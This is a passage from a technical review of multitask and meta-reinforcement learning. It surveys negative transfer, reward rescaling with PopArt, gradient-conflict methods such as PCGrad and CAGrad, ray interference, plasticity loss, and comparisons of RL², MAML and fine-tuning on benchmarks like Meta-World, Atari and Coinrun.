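Zhang and colleagues also trained a single STORM agent on all the games, with a code identifying each one, but it failed to learn effectively. Their own agent avoids this problem partly by sharing less. It divides the games into groups with separate image-processing networks and sends each game through a selection of specialised modules. Comparing shared and separate STORM agents would have shown severe negative transfer, whereas the redesigned agent came close to matching the separate ones. Because its design differs from STORM's, the remaining 3.8-point gap isn't a clean measure of transfer either.

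Many of the highest recent scores on Meta-World show that shared training has improved, but not whether it now beats separate training, because the tables reporting them compare shared agents only with other shared agents. *T3S* reports 80% on MT10 and 65% on MT50 with varying goals. Zhang and colleagues reached 74.5% on MT50 from images, using 15 million steps, and compared this with 72.9% for MOORE, which sees object positions directly and used 100 million. However, their agent had 500 steps per attempt, and they list the older methods with 150, so it had more time to succeed.

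Meta-World is also a narrow test. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* points out that Meta-World's tasks are short, give frequent rewards and resemble one another far more than Atari games do, and that agents usually receive exact positions instead of images. Sharing may help an agent get started on tasks where an expert almost never scores, as may have happened in laser tag on DMLab-30, but frequent rewards may hide this benefit. Exact positions remove another possible benefit, because the agent doesn't have to learn to interpret images. On the other hand, the tasks share one arm and one table, which makes transfer easier than it would be among unrelated tasks, while the small networks in many of the earlier studies made it harder.

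### One task after another

Learning tasks in sequence differs from learning them together because the network starts each new task with weights shaped by earlier ones. Results have been less encouraging when there is only one earlier task. Pretraining on a single Atari game gave mixed results, and *Reset & Distill* found negative transfer even between robot-arm tasks. Tasks that share a robot can therefore help each other when an agent learns them together but interfere when it learns them one after another.

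The benefit of pretraining also depends on how well the agent can learn from scratch. In MiniGrid, Hendawy and colleagues trained networks on a few tasks, then froze the shared modules and used them to learn new tasks. They tested MOORE and a similar network without its rule for keeping the modules different. In one of two tests, the simpler network struggled to match its pretrained version when it learned the new tasks from scratch, while MOORE learned them about as well from scratch as with pretraining. Similarly, a well-tuned agent without pretraining nearly won the Retro Contest.

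Nauman and colleagues found more consistent gains after pretraining on many tasks. They held out 64 tasks, including 20 Atari games and the five hardest Meta-World tasks, and continued training a shared BRC agent on each. On average, this agent needed less data to learn than a new BRC agent. On 15 of the robot tasks, they also gave a new network the recorded experience from pretraining but not the trained weights. The pretrained network still learned faster, so the extra data alone did not explain its advantage.

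These savings don't count the steps spent on pretraining. At 500,000 steps per task, pretraining on the other 45 Meta-World tasks takes 22.5 million steps, while training a new agent for each of the five held-out tasks takes 2.5 million in total. Even if the pretrained agent needed no practice on the held-out tasks, it would save only a ninth of the steps used to pretrain it. Pretraining makes sense if someone needs the first 45 tasks anyway or expects many more new ones.

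The number of earlier tasks may explain why these results are better than those from single-task pretraining. Training on one task can produce behaviour that is useful only for that task, whereas an agent trained on 45 tasks has to learn features that work more widely. Nauman and colleagues tested part of this idea by pretraining agents on either three or six humanoid tasks and then moving them to running, hurdles and a maze. The agents pretrained on six tasks did better.

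*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* offers a possible reason why varied training could help a network adapt to new tasks. In large networks trained on ten Meta-World tasks, many units became dormant, meaning that they had almost stopped responding to any input, but almost none did in networks trained on 50 tasks. Dormant units are a common sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. However, the experiment measured units only during shared training and did not go on to train the networks on new tasks. The studies of single-task pretraining also used different algorithms and network sizes. Isolating the effect of task variety would require pretraining the same network on one task and on many, for the same total number of steps, and then training both versions on the same new task.

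## Why tasks interfere and whether the remedies work

In the robot experiments, the same tasks could produce positive transfer in one network and negative transfer in another, so interference must depend on more than the tasks. Researchers have proposed four main causes of interference: rewards of very different sizes, gradients that conflict, tasks that crowd each other out as the agent learns, and a gradual loss of the network's ability to learn. They have also proposed remedies, but a remedy's success is good evidence for the cause it targets only if the experimenters rule out other reasons for that success.

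### Conditions for safe transfer

Negative transfer is not inevitable. Brunskill and Li (2013) proved in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can use earlier tasks with almost no risk of learning a later one more slowly. Their agent faces a long series of small tasks drawn at random from a few types. The types share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards or in the effects of the actions.

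At first the agent learns each task separately and counts what happens after every action in every state. It then groups tasks with similar counts and builds a model of each type. On a new task, it discards the models that predict badly, and once only one remains, it can use all the data it has stored for that type. Brunskill and Li measured learning by the number of steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one. Leaving out constants, logarithms and one-off costs, their upper limits for each task are

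without transfer: K × S × A

with transfer: K × C + D × C²/Γ²

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and C the number of types, while K depends on how close to the best policy the agent has to get. The last term accounts for identifying the type. It rises with D, the average number of steps from one state to another, and falls with Γ, the smallest difference between two types. In the test, on a grid of 25 squares with four actions, S × A is 100, while C is only 3. The agent learned 13 tasks separately and did substantially better on the 137 that followed.

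If the models are useless, the agent can still learn from its own counts, so its worst case is about the same as without transfer. The proof assumes that no type is very rare, that the agent knows limits on C, D and Γ in advance, and that each task lasts long enough for the agent to identify its type.

Brunskill and Li's agent keeps a separate count for every state and action, so learning one task can't damage what it knows about another. Deep networks don't meet this more basic condition because they use the same weights for different tasks. Atari also has far too many possible screens for an agent to visit and count each one.

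D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that comes closer to deep learning. In their network, each task has its own input and output layers, and all tasks share the layers in between. They studied a procedure that repeatedly fits the network to better estimates of future reward, and limited the average error of each fit. In simplified form,

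average error ≤ a/√n + b/√(nT) + e

where n is the number of samples per task and T the number of tasks. The cost of learning the separate layers is a/√n, the cost of learning the shared layers is b/√(nT), and e is the smallest average error the network could reach. Going from four tasks to 16 halves the cost of the shared layers, because all the tasks contribute data to them. But D'Eramo and colleagues point out that more tasks may also need a larger shared representation, which raises other parts of the limit.

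A limit on the average doesn't rule out negative transfer on individual tasks. The proof also assumes that the samples are independent and come from a fixed distribution, but an agent's data change as its play improves. Most importantly, the proof applies to the network that fits the data best. Training may not find that network, and interference can be one reason.

Their experiments still favoured sharing. On five classic control problems, with 100 runs each, a shared DQN did better than separate DQNs of the same design on Cart-Pole, Acrobot and Mountain-Car. It was slightly slower but more stable on Car-On-Hill, and both approaches solved the easy Inverted-Pendulum problem. The group also pretrained a network on the other four problems before training it on Acrobot. It did best when the shared layers were frozen for the first ten rounds of training and adjusted afterwards, possibly because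 poor updates from the new, random layers would otherwise have damaged useful features.

### Rewards of different sizes

An agent like IMPALA changes its policy in proportion to the difference between the return (total discounted reward) it received and the return it expected. If typical differences are 1,000 points in one game and 10 in another, the first game changes the shared weights 100 times as much. The usual remedy on Atari was to clip each reward to between −1 and 1. This changes the goal of some games, since a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is then worth no more than a pellet. Even after clipping, games with frequent rewards have larger returns than games with rare ones.

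PopArt, the method of Hessel and colleagues, rescales the returns of each game instead. For game i it keeps a running mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, which it updates after each new return G:

μ_i ← (1 − β)μ_i + βG

ν_i ← (1 − β)ν_i + βG²

σ_i = √(ν_i − μ_i²)

The constant β was 0.0003, so the averages moved slowly. For each game, the network outputs a normalised prediction n_i(s) of the return from state s, and the agent learns from the normalised error

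(G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(s)

This error has a similar size in every game. The normalisation has to adapt because returns grow as the agent improves. In Crazy Climber the running mean rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never passed 15.

Changing μ_i and σ_i would also change the network's actual predictions, which are σ_i n_i(s) + μ_i. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w_i and bias b_i of the last layer at the same moment:

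w_i′ = (σ_i/σ_i′)w_i and b_i′ = (σ_i b_i + μ_i − μ_i′)/σ_i′

Suppose the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and the normalised prediction is 1, so the network predicts 60 points. If the mean rises to 70 and the standard deviation to 20, the adjustment changes the normalised prediction to (10 × 1 + 50 − 70)/20 = −0.5. The network still predicts 20 × (−0.5) + 70 = 60 points.

Hessel and colleagues trained shared agents on Atari-57 with and without clipped rewards. Test games began either after a random number of idle moves or from positions taken from human games. The table shows the median human-normalised scores.

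| Rewards in training | Start of test games | Shared IMPALA | Shared IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | Random | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Clipped | Human play | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Unclipped | Random | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Unclipped | Human play | 1.0% | 93.7% |

Without reward clipping, the ordinary agent learned nothing on at least half of the games, while the PopArt agent did almost as well as it had with clipping. PopArt also gives every game its own value output, which adds weights to the network. A control agent with separate value outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, whether or not rewards were clipped, so the extra outputs can't explain PopArt's success.

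This is strong evidence that unequal rewards cause interference. Making the rewards more unequal severely hurt the shared agent's performance, and rescaling them restored it. More even rewards also helped shared agents on DMLab-30 and Meta-World. However, unequal rewards don't explain all the negative transfer on Atari. The original deep experts had a median of 191.8% with clipped rewards, so PopArt closed only about two-fifths of the gap between shared and separate training. The experts might have improved with PopArt too.

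### Gradients that conflict

A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves that task fastest. Suppose a network has only two weights and two tasks, with gradients

g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−0.5, 1)

Raising the first weight helps task 1 and hurts task 2. The inner product of the two tasks' gradients is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, and a negative inner product means the gradients conflict.

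An ordinary shared agent adds the gradients, which gives the update (0.5, 1). For a small step, the effect on each task is proportional to the inner product of the update with that task's gradient. The inner products are 0.5 for task 1 and 0.75 for task 2, so both tasks improve, but more slowly than they would under their own gradients, where the values are 1 and 1.25.

Conflict does more damage when one gradient is much larger than the other. If g_2 were ten times as long, it would be (−5, 10) and the sum would be (−4, 10). The effect on task 1 would then be −4, so a step that improved task 2 would make task 1 worse. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed that the worst case combines conflict, a large difference in size and sharp curvature, which they called the "tragic triad". Sharp curvature means that the gradients change quickly along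 the step, so the dominant task gains less than its gradient predicts and the other task loses more.

Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other:

g_1′ = g_1 − [(g_1·g_2)/|g_2|²] g_2 = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

g_2′ = g_2 − [(g_2·g_1)/|g_1|²] g_1 = (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

Each new gradient is at right angles to the other task's original gradient, so to a first approximation it no longer affects that task. The new gradients sum to (0.8, 1.4), which has an effect of 0.8 on task 1 and 1.0 on task 2. In the example with the larger g_2, PCGrad changes the effect on task 1 from −4 to 0.8. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the procedure for every conflicting pair in random order. It doesn't change gradients that don't conflict.

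Yu, Kumar and colleagues trained a shared SAC agent with PCGrad on Meta-World. It solved all ten tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50, while an ordinary shared SAC agent learned fewer than half in either set. Separate SAC agents eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. This comparison is a reasonable test of transfer because PCGrad only removes conflicts between tasks' gradients, so it would not change the training of the separate agents. The results suggest that sharing reduced the data needed but did not raise the final score.

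The group also tested versions of PCGrad that changed only the direction or only the length of the combined update. Both did worse than full PCGrad, and the length-only version did much worse.

Their direct evidence for the tragic triad is weaker. They trained an agent on two tasks, reaching and pressing a button, and tracked the gradients over the first 100 iterations. Curvature was high throughout and kept rising. Conflicting gradients often both conflicted strongly and differed greatly in size until the PCGrad agent began to learn the button task, and did so less often afterward. This combination may have been holding the agent back, but it may also have become less common because the agent was learning.

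### Plain sums with better tuning

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested whether PCGrad and similar methods were better than a well-tuned ordinary agent. The ordinary agent used unitary scalarization, which means adding up the tasks' losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce, with equal weights. Kurin and colleagues started from an existing SAC program for Meta-World and stabilised it with standard single-task techniques: a larger memory of past play, a penalty on large weights in the policy network, and a different way of normalising rewards. The program stored the original rewards and normalised them only when it drew them from memory, so that similar events no longer had very different rewards.

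With these changes, none of the special methods did significantly better than the plain sum on either MT10 or MT50. PCGrad's average on MT50 was slightly higher than the plain sum's, but a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours. Another method, IMTL, crashed on every run.

Kurin and colleagues suspected that unnormalised rewards had weakened the baseline in the original PCGrad experiments. If so, some of the apparent benefit of removing conflict came from correcting unequal reward sizes. They also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the tasks at each step. In the example above, its update equals 1.5 × g_1 + 1.4 × g_2. With the larger g_2, the weights are 6 and 1.04, so PCGrad boosts the task with the smaller gradient, much as reward normalisation would.

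The example also shows that part of PCGrad's benefit may come from taking bigger steps. Its update (0.8, 1.4) is 44% longer than the plain sum (0.5, 1). If it were scaled down to the same length, its effect would be about 0.55 on task 1 and 0.69 on task 2, compared with 0.5 and 0.75 for the plain sum. PCGrad would then do better than the plain sum on task 1 but worse on task 2.

In the re-test, Kurin and colleagues tuned the methods on MT10 and reused the hyperparameters on MT50. They acknowledged that further tuning might help some methods and that the plain sum might do badly in other settings. A difference that isn't statistically significant can also still be real. But proponents of the more computationally demanding methods now need to show that those methods outperform the plain sum.

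Evidence from supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers instead of rewards, supports the same conclusion. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which is like giving the two tasks different fixed weights, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve between the languages. PCGrad and four other methods each produced a point on that curve, so a suitable fixed weighting could match each method. In most runs, the weights the methods assigned to the tasks barely changed during training.

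Xin and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of checking whether a result is due to chance. Experimenters often try only a few learning rates, then repeat the best one with several seeds. In the translation experiments, the choice of rates to try changed the results six to seven times as much as the seed did. A new method can therefore seem to beat a baseline by far more than the variation between seeds just because the rates tried happened to suit it better than they suited the baseline.

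Another control casts doubt on the role of conflict between tasks. GradDrop randomly deletes parts of the tasks' gradients, with probabilities that depend on whether those gradients point in opposing directions. Kurin and colleagues instead deleted parts at random regardless of conflict and got similar results on a set of face-recognition tasks. They suggested that such methods help mainly by preventing the network from overfitting.

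Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, measured conflict directly, again in supervised learning. They trained the same target tasks alongside different sets of other tasks and found that more conflict was associated with worse optimisation but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new data. This finding applies only partly to multitask reinforcement learning, because Atari and Meta-World agents are usually scored on the tasks they trained on, where optimisation matters more directly.

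*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduces a rival method called CAGrad, also questions PCGrad's rationale. It points out that PCGrad depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. CAGrad instead looks for an update near the average gradient that improves the least-improved task as much as possible.

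CAGrad did well in *T3S*, the paper with the unusually low scores for shared SAC. The table shows that paper's success rates, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | MT10, fixed goals | MT10, varying goals | MT50, fixed goals | MT50, varying goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAC | 47% | 36% | 26% | 25% |
| Shared SAC with separate output layers | 65% | 61% | 29% | 29% |
| CAGrad | 89% | 75% | 63% | 67% |
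| T3S | 95% | 80% | 65% | 65% |

CAGrad beats shared SAC by 39 points on MT10 with varying goals. Kurin and colleagues did not test CAGrad, so their results don't contradict this. But the SAC baseline in this comparison lacks their stabilising changes and scores far below the 62.9% that Hendawy and colleagues listed for the same method. CAGrad would beat that score by about 12 points, though scores from different papers are hard to compare. CAGrad was also slow, taking 10.3 seconds per update on MT10 compared with 0.47 for T3S. It is still unknown whether CAGrad can beat a stabilised plain sum of task losses on Meta-World.

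### Tasks that crowd each other out

Reinforcement learning has a source of interference that supervised learning lacks. A network that learns from correct answers gets useful data however badly it performs. An agent that plays badly rarely sees any reward, so it has little to learn from. In *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind group showed how this can make an agent learn tasks one at a time even when it practises all of them together. (The name comes from a diagram that looks a little like a ray fish.)

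One study analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent sees one of two signals and chooses one of two actions. It earns a point for choosing action 1 after signal 1 or action 2 after signal 2. The policy has a separate weight for each signal and a shared weight that favours one action whatever the signal. Raising the shared weight helps with one signal and hurts with the other.

Let J_1 and J_2 be the probabilities of choosing correctly after each signal, and let p = J_1(1 − J_1) and q = J_2(1 − J_2). With small steps, the two probabilities change at the rates

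rate for J_1 = 2p² − pq

rate for J_2 = 2q² − pq

The pq terms represent the interference between the tasks. Suppose the agent is right half the time after signal 1 and a tenth of the time after signal 2. Then p is 0.25 and q is 0.09, so J_1, for the better-learned task, rises at a rate of 0.1025 while J_2 falls at a rate of 0.0063.

Once the agent has mastered signal 1, p is close to zero and the interference disappears. But by then J_2 may have fallen to 0.05, where it rises at a rate of only about 0.0045, 28 times slower than for a task at 0.5 without interference. The agent's total score therefore plateaus for a long time before the agent learns the second task.

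Schaul and colleagues tested the explanation by removing each of its two proposed causes in turn. They removed the interference by using separate networks for the two signals, and they broke the link between performance and data by choosing actions at random during training or supplying the correct answers. Any one of these changes eliminated the problem. With both causes present, about 20% of runs crossed an extremely flat plateau. In a larger version with eight signals, the agent usually learned a few together and the rest one by one, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

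These experiments show convincingly that crowding out can happen, but not how much it matters in large networks. Schaul and colleagues suggested that it might explain plateaus in some Atari games where an agent has to learn several skills. They acknowledged that plateaus "are not omnipresent in deep RL" and cited IMPALA as a multitask agent with no visible plateaus. Positive transfer might outweigh interference in IMPALA, or population-based training might hide the plateaus by copying agents that had already escaped them.

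One possible remedy is to train more on neglected tasks. T3S does this with a scheduler that chooses tasks more often when their success rates are low or rising slowly. Its scores don't show how much this helps, because T3S also uses a different network from the other methods in the table.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning as training goes on, which researchers call plasticity loss. It matters most when tasks come in sequence, since the network may lose some of its ability to learn before it reaches a new task. One sign is a growing number of dormant units, which McLean and colleagues found in large networks trained on only ten Meta-World tasks. Another is a fall in effective rank, a measure of how many independent dimensions a layer uses.

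Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tracked effective rank while testing a way to compress what a network passes to its final layers. If an earlier layer produces a list of D numbers, z, their agent reduces it to k numbers:

h = Bᵀz

The columns of the matrix B are orthonormal. The researchers chose B at random before training and kept it fixed. For comparison, they also let some agents learn B along with the other weights.

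In the Atari game Phoenix, agents that learned a large B could collapse completely as their effective rank dropped sharply. Agents with a fixed B kept a high rank and learned reliably. But ordinary agents without compression also learned well despite a fairly low rank, so low rank alone doesn't stop learning, and a sudden drop may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Each agent also trained on only one game, so the experiment doesn't show that training on several tasks causes plasticity loss.

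Todorov and Sabatelli trained a shared PPO agent on MT10 with ten seeds and found that compressing its representation to 24 numbers modestly improved its performance. If tasks on MT10 interfered mainly because the shared representation had too few dimensions, compression should have reduced performance, so the result is evidence against that explanation. However, the experiment did not measure interference or include separate agents for each task, so it doesn't show that the improvement came from better transfer. Todorov and Sabatelli interpret the improvement as a secondary effect of constraining the network.

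Resetting weights is a more direct test of plasticity loss. The positive transfer in *Progress & Compress* depended on such resets, which fits the idea that a network learns less easily after earlier training. But a reset also removes features that helped in the old game and hinder learning in the new one, so the benefit could come from removing a bad starting point rather than restoring plasticity.

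### Which causes have been tested directly

Unequal reward size is the only one of the four causes that researchers have both worsened and corrected in a large multitask agent, with a control for the extra weights. Schaul and colleagues show crowding out just as clearly in small problems, but its importance in deep networks is still conjecture. The evidence for plasticity loss in multitask agents is mostly correlational.

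It is less clear whether gradient conflict causes interference. PCGrad directly alters conflicting gradients, and it raised scores in the original experiments. But it also changes the task weights and the length of each step, and its advantage disappeared when Kurin and colleagues improved the baseline. A better test would normalise the rewards, match the average task weights and step lengths, and change only the amount of conflict. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence linking conflict to negative transfer in deep reinforcement learning remains mainly correlational.

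## Whether meta-learned agents could learn new tasks

A shared network that overcomes interference may still perform well only on the tasks it was trained on, whereas meta-RL is meant to prepare an agent for new ones. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) describes this as learning at two levels. The agent adapts to one task at the inner level, and training on many tasks improves the way it adapts at the outer level. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning also carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones, but it need not have an outer level, because ordinary pretraining doesn't score the network on how well it adapts.

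The two best-known meta-learning methods date from 2016 and 2017. One has the agent adapt through its memory, and the other through a few updates to its weights. Both worked well in their original tests, where the new tasks were mostly variations on the training tasks. When later researchers tried tasks that differed more, plain pretraining and fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-learning.

### A memory that does the learning

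Two groups published nearly the same method in November 2016. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) came from Berkeley and OpenAI, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) came mostly from DeepMind. Researchers now often call both versions RL².

The agent is a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. In the version by Duan and colleagues, training begins by drawing a task at random, such as a maze with a target somewhere inside, and clearing the hidden state. The agent then plays several episodes in the same maze. At every step, the network receives the current image, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase

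J(θ) = average over tasks of [R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n]

where R_1 is the reward in the first episode and R_n the reward in the last. Then a new maze begins with an empty memory.

Because the objective also counts later episodes, the agent benefits from exploring early if what it finds helps it later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody has to program this trade-off, because it follows from the objective. The weights are frozen during testing, so any improvement between the first and second episodes must come from the hidden state.

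One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows this with a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among levers, or "arms", with unknown rewards. There were 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave 5 points and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, although this meant giving up points on that pull, and then pulled the best arm four times.

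Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems with 5 to 50 arms and 10 to 500 pulls. It did about as well as human-designed bandit algorithms, except on the hardest version, where it scored 438.9 and the best of those algorithms scored 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate that algorithm, it matched the algorithm's score, so the network could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

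In the maze experiment, the agent trained on 1,000 small mazes and was tested on 1,000 others. It took an average of 52.4 steps to find the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes, which it had never trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. These figures come from the best run, and results varied greatly with the starting weights. The agent had trained with two episodes per maze and got no faster when Duan and colleagues let it play three more, so what it had learned was closely fitted to its training conditions.

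Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in bandits. They trained some agents on pairs of arms whose chances of reward always added up to 100%, so pulling one arm gave information about the other. These agents did well when the odds changed but the arms stayed linked, whereas on pairs of unrelated arms the training hurt performance. Wang and colleagues said they aimed only for good performance on tasks from the training distribution or "slight modifications" of it. Their version of the monkey experiment that DeepMind later publicised used 1,000 pictures for training and another 1,000 for testing. Under the best settings, 43% of seeds reached the best possible performance.

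### Starting weights that adapt quickly

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. The method looks for starting weights from which ordinary training makes fast progress on any task in the distribution, and it needs no special memory.

Let θ be the starting weights and L_i(θ) the loss on task i, which in reinforcement learning is the expected reward with its sign reversed. The inner update adapts the weights to one task:

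θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

The outer update then changes the starting weights to reduce the losses that remain after adaptation:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ_i′)

α and β are the step sizes. For each task, the agent plays some episodes with θ, makes the inner update and plays again with θ_i′. The second set of episodes supplies the data for the outer update. The gradient for the outer update has to account for the effect of θ on θ_i′, so the full method differentiates a gradient.

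An invented example with a single weight shows how this differs from pretraining. Suppose the losses on two tasks are

L_1 = (θ − 1)² and L_2 = 3(θ + 1)²

Pretraining minimises the sum of the two tasks' losses and settles at θ = −0.5, where the total loss is 3.0. If α is 0.15, one inner update covers 30% of the distance to the best weight for task 1 and 90% for task 2. MAML therefore starts close to the best weight for task 1, at about 0.88. The total loss there is 10.7, much higher than after pretraining. But after one update on each task, each made from the same starting weight, the total loss is 0.11 for MAML and 1.11 for pretraining.

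In the reinforcement learning tests, Finn and colleagues varied one property of a task at a time. A point had to reach different goals in a square, and two simulated robots, a cheetah and a four-legged "ant", had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. MAML adapted to the running tasks within two or three updates and did much better than networks that started from scratch or had been pretrained on the same tasks. Pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from scratch.

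These baselines were fair, but the tasks put pretraining at an unusual disadvantage. The robot can't tell from its observations whether running forward or backward will earn reward. A single policy trained on both tasks gains little on average by running either way, so it learns little from pretraining. This problem disappears when the agent can see which task it faces.

### New variations and new tasks

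Yu, Quillen and colleagues argued in their paper on Meta-World that meta-RL promised agents that could learn new tasks, but most researchers had tested them only on variations of a known task. Running backward instead of forward, for example, changes one setting, while opening a window after learning to push a puck involves a different object and a different sequence of movements. They also wrote that no one should expect an agent to learn quickly to open a door if it has never met anything like one. More recently, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents built on language models, between unseen tasks in a familiar environment and environments that may have different states, actions and dynamics.

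Meta-World includes two tests with held-out tasks. The agent trains on ten tasks in ML10 and 45 in ML45, and in each test it then gets a small amount of experience on five held-out tasks. The designers chose training tasks that resembled the held-out ones and gave the agent no task label. They tested RL², MAML and PEARL, which condenses recent experience into a short code and feeds it to the policy. The table shows average maximum success rates over ten seeds.

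| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

RL² learned the ten training tasks of ML10 well but scored 51 points lower on the new ones. MAML's score fell less, partly because it had learned the training tasks less well. Training on more tasks improved MAML's score on new tasks but not RL²'s, although the two tests did not isolate the effect of task variety. Yu and colleagues concluded that existing methods could not yet generalise effectively to entirely new tasks, though they said some had shown meaningful generalisation.

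The success rates don't measure how much transfer there was, because Yu and colleagues compared the three methods only with one another, not with agents trained from scratch. With five held-out tasks, an agent that always succeeded on two easy ones and failed the other three would average 40%.

### Fine-tuning as a baseline

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) supplied the missing baselines on three other benchmarks in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. Pieter Abbeel had himself helped develop meta-reinforcement learning as a co-author of the RL² and MAML papers. Their main baseline was a multitask agent fine-tuned on the new task with the same algorithm. They also trained agents from scratch.

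They compared these with RL², PEARL and Reptile. Reptile is a simpler method related to MAML that takes several gradient steps on one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way toward the resulting weights. Not every method worked with every benchmark's algorithm, so they tested RL² only on the first benchmark and PEARL only on the other two.

| | Coinrun | RLBench | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
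| Training set | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 10 robot-arm tasks | Up to 10 games |
| New tasks | 20 levels | 1 task, in each of five splits | 5 games |
| Fine-tuning against meta-RL | Better than RL² and Reptile | Equal to Reptile, better than PEARL | Similar to Reptile, better than PEARL |
| Fine-tuning against training from scratch | Better | Better | No consistent advantage |

Coinrun is a platform game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. After 100 million steps of pretraining, each agent got 2 million steps on each unseen level. The fine-tuned multitask agent learned fastest and finished with the highest score, regardless of the number of training levels. Reptile improved less, and RL², whose weights stayed frozen, did not improve at all. With 10,000 training levels, RL² had averaged 7.8 points on those levels, slightly above the multitask agent's 7.5, so poor training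 does not explain its failure to improve on unseen ones.

Whether a meta-learned agent can learn new tasks might depend on the choice of game. *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2020) had earlier tested RL² on Coinrun and noted that the original game requires no exploration. An agent therefore discovers little in one attempt that would help in the next. Alver and Precup changed the game by placing the coin at either the far left or the far right. After training on 100,000 levels, their agent searched for the coin in its first episode on an unseen level and went straight to it in the second.

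Mandi and colleagues cite Alver and Precup's study as consistent with their own, but it is only partly so. Alver and Precup found severe overfitting with small training sets, and RL² needed about 10,000 levels to close the gap between familiar and unseen ones. With enough levels and information worth remembering, though, RL² could adapt, but only to new levels of the same game.

The amount of practice also favoured fine-tuning. If an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, as in Alver and Precup's version, 2 million steps allow at least 2,000 attempts at a level. RL² trains an agent to improve within a few attempts. Fine-tuning is the better choice when thousands of attempts are possible, but the result is weaker evidence about which method is better after two.

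RLBench is a harder test of novelty. One simulated arm performs tasks such as picking up a cup, pressing a button or turning on a lamp, and gets a reward only for success. Mandi and colleagues took 11 tasks and held out a different one in each of five experiments. The fine-tuned agent, given no demonstration of the new task, did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch.

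The multitask agent had some of this advantage before it practised the new task, but the amount of transfer depended on which task was missing from the training set. Before practice, the agent pressed the button successfully 63% of the time, picked up the cup 36% of the time, and succeeded at the lamp task 3% of the time. It never succeeded at the other two tasks.

PEARL began at about the same level as the other pretrained agents but did not improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different that the agent could recognise each one from a single image, so it did not need to learn to use its code for recent experience, and the code was useless on new tasks. Their Atari results support this explanation. PEARL failed to adapt to new games by updating its code, but when the researchers fine-tuned its weights on three of them, it did about as well as the other pretrained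 agents.

This also helps reconcile the study with the original MAML results. Pretraining did well when the agent could identify its task from a single observation, but badly when it had to discover by trial which of two identical-looking tasks it faced. The evidence against meta-RL is therefore strongest for tasks agents can easily tell apart.

On Atari, the test games were Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider, with ten seeds and 100,000 steps of practice per game. Training from scratch was competitive throughout. Reptile's ten-game agent clearly outperformed a fresh network on Assault but did worse on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. These results fit the earlier, mixed findings on transfer between Atari games, but they only weakly test what pretraining could do, because the agents pretrained for only 1 million steps. With ten games, that is about 100,000 steps per game, no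 more than the agents later got on each new game.

### Positive transfer and its cost

Mandi and colleagues set out to compare two kinds of pretraining, but their gains over training from scratch on Coinrun and RLBench also show positive transfer to tasks outside the training set. These tasks were new variations in Coinrun and new tasks for the same robot in RLBench.

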